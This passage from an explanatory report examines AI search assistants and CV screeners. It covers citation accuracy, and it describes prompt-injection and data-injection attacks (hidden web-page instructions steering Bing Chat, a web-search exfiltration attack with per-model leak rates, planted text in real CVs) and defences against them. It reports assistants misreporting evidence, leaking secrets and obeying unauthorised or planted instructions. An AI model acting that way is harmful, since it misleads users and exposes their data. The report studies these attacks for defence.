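citation precision = 5/6 ≈ 83%

A developer could raise the precision to 100% by deleting the citation to page C without improving the answer, so the two measures should be used together. Neither shows whether the answer is true. The price may be right even though it has no citation, and the first sentence counts as supported even if pages A and B copied a wrong speed from the same advertisement.

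Search assistants rely on readers to catch such faults by opening the sources, but hardly anyone does. *User First Intelligence* cites a finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages showing one.

### Accuracy on news

In one of the first large tests of these assistants, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Fortune (2025), the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Two paid versions got more answers right than the free ones but also more wrong, which the Columbia Journalism Review attributes to their tendency to give a definite wrong answer when they could have declined.

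People rarely ask an assistant to trace a quotation to its article, and an ordinary search engine does it well. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested more typical questions, such as why the United States had bombed Yemen. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), which includes missing citations and claims that the cited page doesn't support, followed by accuracy (20%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

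The questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave them an extra way to fail, and the judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result. But the BBC had used a similar method some months earlier, and on its own questions the share of answers with a significant problem had since fallen from 51% to 37%. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

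Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, got much better results. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day, in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate than Grok 4.

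Assistants were right nine times in ten in Suzgun and colleagues' test but had serious faults in nearly half their answers in the EBU's. The later test used newer systems, but the two tests also measured different things. The EBU's journalists judged a whole answer, including its sources and context, while Suzgun and colleagues asked for a single fact and included the right answer among five options. When they removed the options, scores fell by 16–17% on average. They also point out that search engines find the BBC easily, so accuracy on less prominent sources is probably lower.

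Over 70% of the errors came from retrieval, meaning the chatbot found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found the right source, it usually gave the right answer. Retrieval failures also explain why all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources gave different details. A team whose assistant makes similar mistakes should probably work on its search before paying for a better model.

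Chatbots can also accept a false assumption in a question. When Suzgun and colleagues altered a fact in the question, chatbots' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. If the clerk confuses two products and asks why the manufacturer recalled the Alba 20, the assistant may explain a recall that never happened.

### Accuracy of Google's AI Overviews

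Google's AI Overviews can be correct even when the pages they cite don't support them. The New York Times had a start-up, Oumi, run 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. But according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*, more than half of the correct ones linked to pages that didn't fully support them, and this was more common with the newer model. Google objected that the question set contains errors, that people don't search for such things, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

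Xu and colleagues avoided the second objection by using trending searches. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each one against every page its overview cited. They found that 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The true figure is probably lower, because their software didn't read videos or social media posts, and weather pages had often changed by the time it fetched them. If the videos and posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

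Agnoli and colleagues got a far worse result for health questions. In September 2026 they put 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, and that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If the pages they couldn't read supported statements at the same rate, citation recall was roughly 0.79 × 0.567, or 45%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages advised.

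Yet Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the highest share of any category. The results differ partly because Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page attached to that particular statement. The questions also differed, since popular searches are mostly short and the HealthBench questions had a median of 31 words. Neither study shows how much each difference contributes.

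Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, the grading model that Google had criticised. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with 19. In 16 of those 19, they found support that HallOumi had missed. Google's criticism therefore has some merit, but the 56.7% figure already includes a correction for these mistakes.

The health overviews also did poorly on substance, earning 38.2% of the points available under the physicians' criteria. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. Some of the lost points reflect brevity, because an overview averages 283 words and the criteria reward thoroughness. The missing citations are harder to excuse, since 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions had none, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

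Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites had little to do with whether those sites supported the claims. Agnoli and colleagues found no link between how well sources supported an answer and its medical accuracy. So a builder has to test the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the citations separately.

### Three kinds of manipulation

All these errors happened without an attacker. Someone who wants the assistant to recommend the Alba 20 can try to cause such an error in three ways.

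A planted instruction, often invisible to people, tells any AI that reads the page to recommend the scanner. This is indirect prompt injection. A false page reports made-up facts, such as the Alba 20 coming first in a laboratory test that never took place, but contains no instruction. This is data injection on the web. Promotional text may be entirely true, but its author wrote it so that assistants will select and repeat it. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with SEO.

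Even perfect separation of instructions from data would help only against the planted instruction. Detecting the false test requires comparing it with independent sources, which fails if the forger wrote several of them. Promotional text is harder still to deal with because much of it is legitimate and useful, such as a manufacturer's clear table of specifications.

Nobody knows how many of the pages that assistants cite are false, but many are easy to produce. Anyone can now generate three reviews of a scanner in a minute and present them as independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 91.2% of them had citations. Of the cited pages that a detector could read, it labelled about 16% as AI-written, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). Such detectors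 make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate.

The evidence that promotional text works is weaker than marketers suggest. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, which surveys research on generative engine optimization (GEO) from 2023 to 2026, points out that an assistant may cite a page for a claim the page doesn't support, or cite it to criticise it, so counting citations overstates what a company has gained. The survey also recommends matched tests on several search engines before anyone concludes that one technique works on all of them, which seems right because the engines share few sources.

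AI search engines seem to favour independent coverage over companies' own sites and social media posts. In controlled experiments described in *User First Intelligence*, they did so more than Google's ordinary search. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to promote a product on its own website, but gives it a stronger reason to plant a favourable article on someone else's.

### From Bing Chat to leaks through web search

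Planted instructions have the longest experimental record. In early 2023, Bing Chat ran in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and could read whatever page the user had open. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page could steer the assistant even when the user couldn't see them. The attacker had to supply only the aim, and Bing Chat worked out the details. It ran further searches for evidence to support the planted claim, misreported what it found, and displayed sources selectively.

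The citations made this worse, because an answer with links looks as if someone has checked it. Greshake and colleagues ran these demonstrations on an early product, though, and did not measure how often they worked.

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that steals data through an assistant with web access. The assistant could open web pages and read a company's internal documents, which included a secret about a project. A user asked it only to summarise a blog post, which contained hidden text. In a successful attack, the assistant looked up the secret, put it into a web address and requested that address with its ordinary web tool. The attacker's server then recorded the secret.

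They tried 89 attack texts in 12 versions each, or 1,068 attempts per model, on 28 models:

| Model | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4 and four others | 0.0% |

Model size had no consistent effect on how often models leaked. The larger of two Hermes models leaked far less often than the smaller one, but among the Qwen3 models, larger models leaked more often. Models from the same company tended to have similar results, which suggests that training matters more than size. Rall and colleagues attribute the low leak rates of OpenAI's models to the company's instruction hierarchy.

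The test made attacks easier in two ways. The assistant went straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it into the search results, and the model's own training was the only defence. But many of the attack texts were old and publicly known, and each version had only one try, which made success harder. Even if the attempts were a random sample of such attacks, zero successes in 1,068 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and new attacks written for a particular model could do better. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so although the figures show how much models can differ, a builder still has to test the model that the application will use.

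### Planted instructions on the public web

Laboratory tests don't show whether anyone is planting such text. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most pages containing them were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place, then checked the results by hand.

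Most of the remaining cases were fairly tame. Some site owners hid joke instructions that would change an assistant's tone. Others asked it to add context to its summaries, told it to stay away, or tried to get it to recommend their business. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

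In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 archive and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. Site operators had written 81% of the instructions themselves. A further 18% were in material that sites hosted for others, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user contributions.

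The researchers added about 2,000 pages from two other search services and sorted the instructions by purpose. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to find out whether a visitor was a bot, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. On one site, 540 pages had instructions for AI readers to treat the page as the authority on its subject, distrust other sources and cite it. About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page. Of the pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

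Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 instructions embedded in web pages by having 13 models summarise the pages. The models rarely obeyed the instructions; small models did so in 4.2% of runs, and commercial models such as GPT in 0.6%. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

Neither scan shows how much harm planted instructions have done. A scan can find an instruction on a page, but it can't establish whether an assistant read it, followed it, or whether anyone lost money or data because of it. A summarising test doesn't measure harm either, because it doesn't include an assistant with tools that could act on the instruction. Harm could be close to zero despite thousands of instructions, or serious if a particular company's assistant opened a page containing just one.

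Both scans searched for known phrases, so they missed new or disguised wording. They also missed most social media, which Common Crawl leaves out. If a site sends its instruction only to AI visitors, the archived copy wouldn't contain it. This kind of search also can't find false pages and promotional text, which contain no instruction and may well be the more common way to mislead a search assistant.

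### Restricting the sources

The simplest measure is to limit the assistant to a list of approved sites. This reduces all three kinds of manipulation and can improve accuracy, since most errors come from retrieving the wrong source. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer planted instructions on the most popular sites than on obscure ones. For questions about medicines or tax, official sites may be all the assistant needs.

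The list is harder to make for scanners. A list of manufacturers' sites would be biased, and a list of large review sites would leave out the small forum where someone explains that the feeder jams after a year. A reputable site can also host text written by strangers, such as customer reviews on a shop's site, so the list should name sections of a site where possible. The builder also has to make a separate list for each language, or the list will build the Hindi problem into the application.

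The format in which a model receives a page also affects how often it follows planted instructions. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, models followed 3.9% of them when given plain text extracted from the page's code, which keeps hidden text but removes the signs that it was hidden. The rate was 1.1% with either a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it or the page's full code. However, 20.3% of the full-code runs failed, mostly because the code was too long, compared with 3.5% of the snapshot runs. Software could also delete whatever a person couldn't see, which should remove most of the planted instructions now on the web, but an attacker who knows this can write the instruction in visible text.

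### Reading pages in isolation

When one model reads all the retrieved pages together, each page can affect what the answer says about the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine this in a case study that compares three designs for a product recommender. Given a category, such as toasters, the application finds products in an online store and summarises the advantages and drawbacks that customers mention in reviews. It can't buy anything, so the worst result is a bad recommendation.

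The first approach gives the model all the reviews in one prompt. This takes no effort from the customer, but a single review can contain an instruction to recommend a different product.

The second design requires the model to cite a passage from a review for every advantage and drawback. The customer can then check why a product made the list, but has to read the passages and perhaps count them, since a drawback may come from one buyer or from fifty. The citations also don't show why a product is missing, so if a malicious review led the model to drop a good scanner, the customer would have no passage to check.

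The third uses the map-reduce pattern. A separate model call reads each review and fills in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and the application combines the results and recommends the products with the best totals. An instruction in one review can't affect the calls that read the others. If the Alba 20 has 200 reviews, each marked yes or no for "easy to use", one malicious review can change the share of yes answers by at most half a percentage point, and an ordinary fake review could do the same.

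This design is less flexible because someone has to choose the categories beforehand, and a customer who has never bought a scanner may not think of "jams often". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose the categories, which it can do before it reads any reviews. The design also doesn't protect against fake reviews, which the store has to detect by other means.

Isolation is harder on the open web than in a store, where each review belongs to one product and code can ensure that it affects only that product. A web page can discuss any product, and a page by the Alba 20's manufacturer may contain false claims about its rivals. The application could have each call return the product's name, the claim and the supporting passage, and then ignore claims on a manufacturer's page about other companies' products. It would still need a way to recognise a review site that a manufacturer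 runs under another name.

### Keeping private data away from the web

Rall and colleagues' attack needed an assistant that could read internal documents and the web in the same session. If the session that browses has no access to private data, a planted instruction can't make it leak any. For the scanner, one session can receive only the question, search the web and write a comparison. A second session, without web access, can then read the comparison alongside the office's budget and existing contracts. The comparison is still untrusted text and may mislead the second session, but that session can't send anything out. Assistants that combine browsing with a mailbox need the same separation.

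Withholding documents doesn't help if the question is confidential. A query such as "employment lawyer dismissal finance director" discloses information to the search company even without an attack. The model may also add details to its queries from earlier in the conversation that the user didn't expect it to search for. An application for sensitive work could show the user each query before sending it, or use code to remove client and staff names.

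The answer can also leak data through the address of a remote image that loads as soon as the answer appears, or of a link that the user clicks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list both among the risks for chatbots. The application can refuse to load remote images, and can open or display only addresses that exactly match one the search engine returned. In Rall and colleagues' test, the assistant had to build a new address to hold the secret, so code that enforced the exact-match rule would have blocked the request however persuasive the hidden text was.

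The rule also stops the assistant from following links on a page or using a site's own search box, and a comparison of scanners may need both. The builder can allow them on a few sites that have no reason to collect the data and don't pass requests on to others. Even with fixed addresses, a secret could still leak, because a server's owner can see which of its pages the assistant requests, and an instruction could make that choice depend on the secret. Such a leak would be slow, and keeping the secret out of the session would prevent it.

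## Screening job applications

The main risk with a CV screener is an unfair ranking, and keeping secrets out of the session does little to prevent that. Suppose the accounts office advertises for a clerk and receives 400 applications, each with a CV and a letter. It wants to interview 20 people.

### From application to shortlist

Careful screening takes five steps:

1. Ordinary code extracts the text of the CV and the letter.
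2. A model turns the advertisement into a list of criteria, and a recruiter corrects the list.
3. A separate model call checks each application against the criteria.
4. Ordinary code ranks the applications.
5. A recruiter reviews the result and decides whom to invite.

When a job application is a PDF, software that copies out its text also gives the model any hidden text, such as words in the same colour as the background. Running OCR on images of the pages is slower and misreads some characters, but it leaves out most hidden text without anyone having to recognise it as suspicious.

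For the clerk's job, the second step might produce this list:

| Criterion | Weight | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of bookkeeping | Required | Number of years, with the supporting passage |
| Experience with invoicing software | Required | Yes, no or unclear, with the passage |
| Accounting qualification | 2 points | Yes, no or unclear, with the passage |
| Spoken German | 1 point | Yes, no or unclear, with the passage |

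The recruiter also has to decide whether a missing required item leads to rejection, a question to the applicant or an exception. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) points out that if nobody decides this, the outcome depends on the model's interpretation. The letter goes through the same check, as a second source of evidence. Awarding points for an enthusiastic letter would mostly reward good writing, which any applicant can now get from a language model.

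How reliably a model responds to changes in a CV depends on the form of answer it is asked to give. Roy and colleagues wrote 210 synthetic CVs for 14 jobs, removed required qualifications from some and added preferred ones to others, and checked whether the judgements of four open-weight models moved in the right direction. Scores from 0 to 100 did so most reliably, while decisions to shortlist or reject often didn't change at all. For a software engineer's job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the CV every time.

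When the models compared CVs side by side, the order also affected their choices. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs, the strongest was picked most often when it came last. This is a good reason to score applications separately, even when there are no attacks.

The same score can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the pass mark that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions, and it ranged from 53 to 73 across models. If the office changed models but kept a pass mark of 60, it would change who got through.

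Recruiters can more easily check a separate answer for each criterion, but the model can still get those answers wrong. When three required qualifications were missing, detection rates ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Requiring the model to quote a passage for every "yes", as in record extraction, should help, because the application contains no passage that supports a missing qualification.

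The recruiter's review is also a weaker check than it sounds. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. The review is more independent if the recruiter reads the application before seeing its score. It also makes sense to read a random sample of low-ranked applications.

Colleagues can also pressure a screener, for example by asking it to waive a requirement for a friend. Models given only the hiring rule obeyed 65% of such requests from users who lacked the authority to make them. Stating each user's permissions and marking the request as user text cut this to about 1%. The screening software should still check permissions in ordinary code and record any waiver as an exception, so that nobody later thinks the applicant met the requirement.

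### How much agreement to expect

Most screening judgements have no known correct answer to check against. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, matched real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and had models label each pair a strong match, a potential match or no match. Three models gave the same label to only 21% of 463 pairs. A small DeepSeek model rated 80% of the candidates as strong or potential matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 20% that way.

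These were small or cheap models from 2025, and stronger ones may agree more. People didn't agree much either. Three annotators with experience hiring in software and machine learning judged 61 pairs, and all three agreed on whether the candidate was a match in only 25 of them.

An employer can therefore test whether a screener applies the stated criteria, as Roy and colleagues did. Testing whether the screener finds the best people is much harder, and neither study tracked how applicants performed in the job.

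### Four designs and what an applicant can still gain

The five steps above are one of four designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare in a case study on CV screening. The simplest puts the job requirements and all the CVs into a single prompt and asks for a ranking. This takes no effort from the recruiter, though a model may struggle with more than a few dozen CVs at once. An applicant who plants an instruction in a CV can raise their own rank and lower the rank of others, such as everyone who has worked for a particular company.

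Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the first of these effects. They had two models rank ten equally qualified applicants for an IT support job, with planted text in one CV. When the text was an instruction, it raised that CV by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, from the average rank of 5.5 to first, so DeepSeek must have put the CV at or near the top almost every time. A sentence of praise with no command worked just as well on DeepSeek but had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini.

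The benefit of putting an instruction in a CV shrank as more applicants did it, and had almost gone when eight of the ten CVs contained one. This is partly because eight CVs can't all come first. When half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, an instruction in a less experienced applicant's CV still moved it up 6.5 places with DeepSeek. Both models are now old and the test used only one job description, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current products.

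Another design keeps the CVs away from the model, so instructions planted in them have no effect. The model writes search queries from the recruiter's request and the job requirements, and a search program returns the CVs whose text is most similar to those queries. Applicants can still raise their own ranking by copying the wording of the advertisement, but they can push others down only by moving above them. But similarity is a crude measure, so a CV that discusses bookkeeping at length may rank above one that lists ten years of it in a single line.

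Recruiters may also want a summary of the best candidates, but adding one makes the system vulnerable to planted instructions again. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV and copies the advertisement's wording has a good chance of reaching the top group. The model then reads that instruction together with the other finalists' CVs.

The five steps follow the map-reduce design, which lets the recruiter use any criteria. An applicant who plants an instruction in their application can make the model report full marks or ten years of experience for them, but can't change what it reports about other applicants.

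Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard this as robust, because an applicant could achieve as much by sending a better-looking CV. That is less reassuring for a screener than for their product recommender, where one bad review among 200 hardly changes the total. Each CV determines one applicant's score, so a false score can give that applicant one of the 20 interviews.

The fourth design uses the dual LLM pattern to write the summary safely. The privileged model writes a sentence with gaps, such as "Candidate A has N more years of experience than candidate B", and a short program to fill them. Quarantined models read the CVs one at a time and return each candidate's years of experience, and the program does the subtraction. If A has six years and B has four, an instruction in A's CV could make the model reading it return twelve, so that N becomes eight instead of two, but it couldn't add praise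 or a remark about B. Showing the source passage beside each number would let the recruiter catch the false value. The drawback is that the summary is stiff and can't mention anything the template doesn't cover.

### Hidden text in real CVs

Planted text also occurs in CVs outside the laboratory. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research. One set of 83,277 covers July 2024 to November 2025, and the other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

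They built two detectors. The first uses rules to find text that a reader would probably not see, because it is tiny or barely differs from the background, and has a language model judge only those excerpts. This takes 1.35 seconds per CV and costs about a hundredth of a cent. The second turns the pages into images and has a model that can read images compare them with the extracted text. It takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. Both detectors worked on 62,029 CVs, and the researchers checked samples by hand:

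| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate from these samples that precision is 86% for the rule-based detector and 93% for the image comparison. The rule-based detector's false alarms were typically harmless leftovers, such as decorative text or fragments of a file converter's watermark. The image comparison sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

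The researchers then ran the cheaper, rule-based detector on everything. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound, but the detector can both overcount and undercount. At 86% precision, about 280 of the flagged CVs would be false positives. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 unflagged CVs, but up to 3% of unflagged CVs, or some 1,800, could still contain it, which is more than both detectors found together. "About 1%" is probably the right order of magnitude, but I would not treat it as a firm minimum.

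Most of the hidden text (90.5% in the newer set and 95.7% in the older one) contained no command. It consisted of lists of skills, requirements copied from the advertisement, and extra jobs or certificates. This is data injection, though some of it may be true, since an applicant might hide a list of real skills to satisfy a keyword filter. The commands in the rest were all readable sentences. The researchers found no strings optimised by computer to attack a particular model.

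The trend is less alarming than the paper's abstract implies when it reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the older set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer set, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, although the number of such CVs still grew because more people applied. The cases from 2019 predate screening by language models and were presumably aimed at older keyword filters. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of discovery caused the fall, but they can't test either idea with their data.

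All these figures measure attempts. The CVs came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the planted text on live systems, so nobody knows whether it got anyone an interview.

### Whether planted text works

Controlled tests give some idea of what it could do. Mu and colleagues took 150 pairs of jobs and candidates, planted four kinds of text at four places in the profile, and counted an attack as successful if the model's label improved. These are the results for some of the models, averaged over the four places:

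| Model | Command to approve | Invented experience | Hidden keywords | False change to the job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |

On most models, the strongest attack was a notice claiming that the employer had lowered the requirements. Hidden keywords were the weakest, although real applicants most often hide lists of skills. Keywords may work better in practice, because many products filter by keyword before a language model reads the application.

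The two rows for GPT-5 mini show that the model resists most attacks when it is set to reason for longer. OpenAI's method of safety training, which Mu and colleagues suggest made the GPT-5 models vulnerable, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some of the successful attacks may also be due to chance, since the models ran at their default randomness settings and can change a label without any attack.

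The most worrying result is that an attack raised the models' acceptance rate from about 5% to 42% for the 19 candidates whom all three human annotators had judged unsuitable.

Mu and colleagues also tried two defences, apparently on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. One added a line to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other, FIDS, trained the model on 10,000 general examples to point out instructions that don't belong in the data.

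| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Candidates accepted when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46% |
| Rule in the prompt | 32% | 34% |
| FIDS | 27% | 36% |
| Both | 16% | 27% |

Using both defences stopped more than half of the successful attacks, but about two in five of the honest candidates also lost their acceptance. Some of those rejections may not be mistakes, since there is little agreement on who is suitable. Still, an employer is unlikely to accept a security measure that changes so many screening decisions. False changes to the requirements succeeded 81% of the time with or without the rule in the prompt.

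*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports a much better result, with the attack success rate falling from 100% to zero. Its defense removes text that a browser would not display, cleans up disguised characters and deletes phrases that address the evaluator. It then puts the remaining text inside a "fence" of delimiters, a technique called spotlighting. The test used 104 synthetic documents, 72 of them with planted text. The fence alone also brought the success rate to zero.

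The test used a short program as the screener instead of a language model. The program looks for commands only outside the fenced text and the employer's instructions, so a command inside the fence can't affect the outcome. The zero rate is therefore an assumption built into the program, not a finding about real models. Barach acknowledges this and expects the true rate to be above zero.

Barach maintains that one conclusion still carries over, that separating the text works better than filtering it. Filtering left 16.7% of attacks effective. But this ranking follows from the same assumption, because if the program treats separation as perfect, any filter that misses an attack must rank below it.

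Roy and colleagues tried similar protection on real models. Without it, planted instructions succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Adding a warning and putting marks between all the words of the CV brought this below 6% in the best cases, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the instructions. This kind of protection is easy to add and worth having, but the employer has to test it on the model it will use. Roy and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

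In the same study, an improper request or planted text reversed a decision in 93 cases. In all of them, the model's stated reasons contained a new fault, such as a claim, unsupported by the CV, that the applicant met a requirement. Recruiters can therefore catch attacks they would miss from the score alone by comparing the reasons with the CV.

### What to do with a flagged applicant

ResumeShield's detector, unlike its fence, doesn't depend on the simulated screener. It found 68 of the 72 documents with planted text, a recall of 94%, and flagged none of the 32 clean ones. But 32 documents are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 9% of clean documents would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 32.

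Suppose the rate is 1%, and 100 of 10,000 applications contain planted text, which is close to the share at hireEZ:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| No planted text | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Of the 193 flagged applicants, 99 have done nothing wrong. The chance that a flagged applicant is guilty is

94 / (94 + 99) ≈ 49%

so automatic rejection would punish more innocent people than guilty ones. The detector looks accurate on paper, but honest applicants outnumber the others by 99 to 1, and a small error rate among them adds up.

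A lower false positive rate helps more than a higher recall. The hireEZ samples suggest that the rule-based detector wrongly flagged about 0.18% of honest CVs. At that rate, it would wrongly flag only 18 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Acting only when both detectors flag a CV would be safer, since all 100 of these cases that the researchers checked were true positives. However, it would miss roughly three in ten of the cases they could confirm or estimate.

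General-purpose injection detectors do much worse on CVs. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained planted text that both of the team's own detectors had found. One tool caught only seven of the 100, and another caught five. The third, DataSentinel, caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 honest applicants. These tools look for commands, but a hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a CV and differs only in being hidden.

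Barach recommends sending flagged applications to a person, with the evidence attached, and never rejecting them automatically. Unusual formatting often comes from the templates and tools an applicant has access to, so false alarms may affect some groups more than others.

In the accounts office, the screening software could first remove the hidden text and score the visible part as usual, so the hidden text doesn't affect the applicant's score while someone looks into it. A recruiter sees the excerpt and where it was on the page, and clears the flag if it is a watermark or leftover template text. If the text looks deliberate, the office can ask the applicant about it, because a paid CV writer or a downloaded template may have put it there.

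The office should write down its policy for handling flagged applications before the first case arises. Hiding a list of real skills in an application is a lesser offence than inventing a certificate or planting a command, and treating them alike seems harsh. The scoring model shouldn't see the flag, because honest applicants can easily suffer when a model judges who has cheated, as the rule that told a model to punish cheats shows.

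None of these measures detects a false claim made in visible text. An invented certificate passes every check for hidden text, so the office still has to ask the issuing body or a former employer whether it is real.

### Unequal treatment without an attack

A screener can also be unfair when every applicant is honest. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicant profiles for real US job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with white-sounding names more often, by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by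 race or gender.

That is some progress, but a preference in the other direction is still unequal treatment. The result also depends on what the model has to produce. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions with the same work history. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. An employer that uses a model both to shortlist people and to suggest their pay should test the two tasks separately.

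Models can also favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs.

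The models date from about 2024, and real applicants use a mixture of tools, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. Two simple remedies reduced the preference by 17% to 63%: telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, and taking a majority vote with smaller models that are worse at recognising their own style. Extracting facts for fixed criteria, as in the clerk's example, should also reduce the influence of style.

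### Legal duties in the EU and the US

According to Gao and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires them to be assessed for conformity and monitored in use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so employers should check which date is now in force. CVs are also personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and restricts significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, and a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it may not meet that standard.

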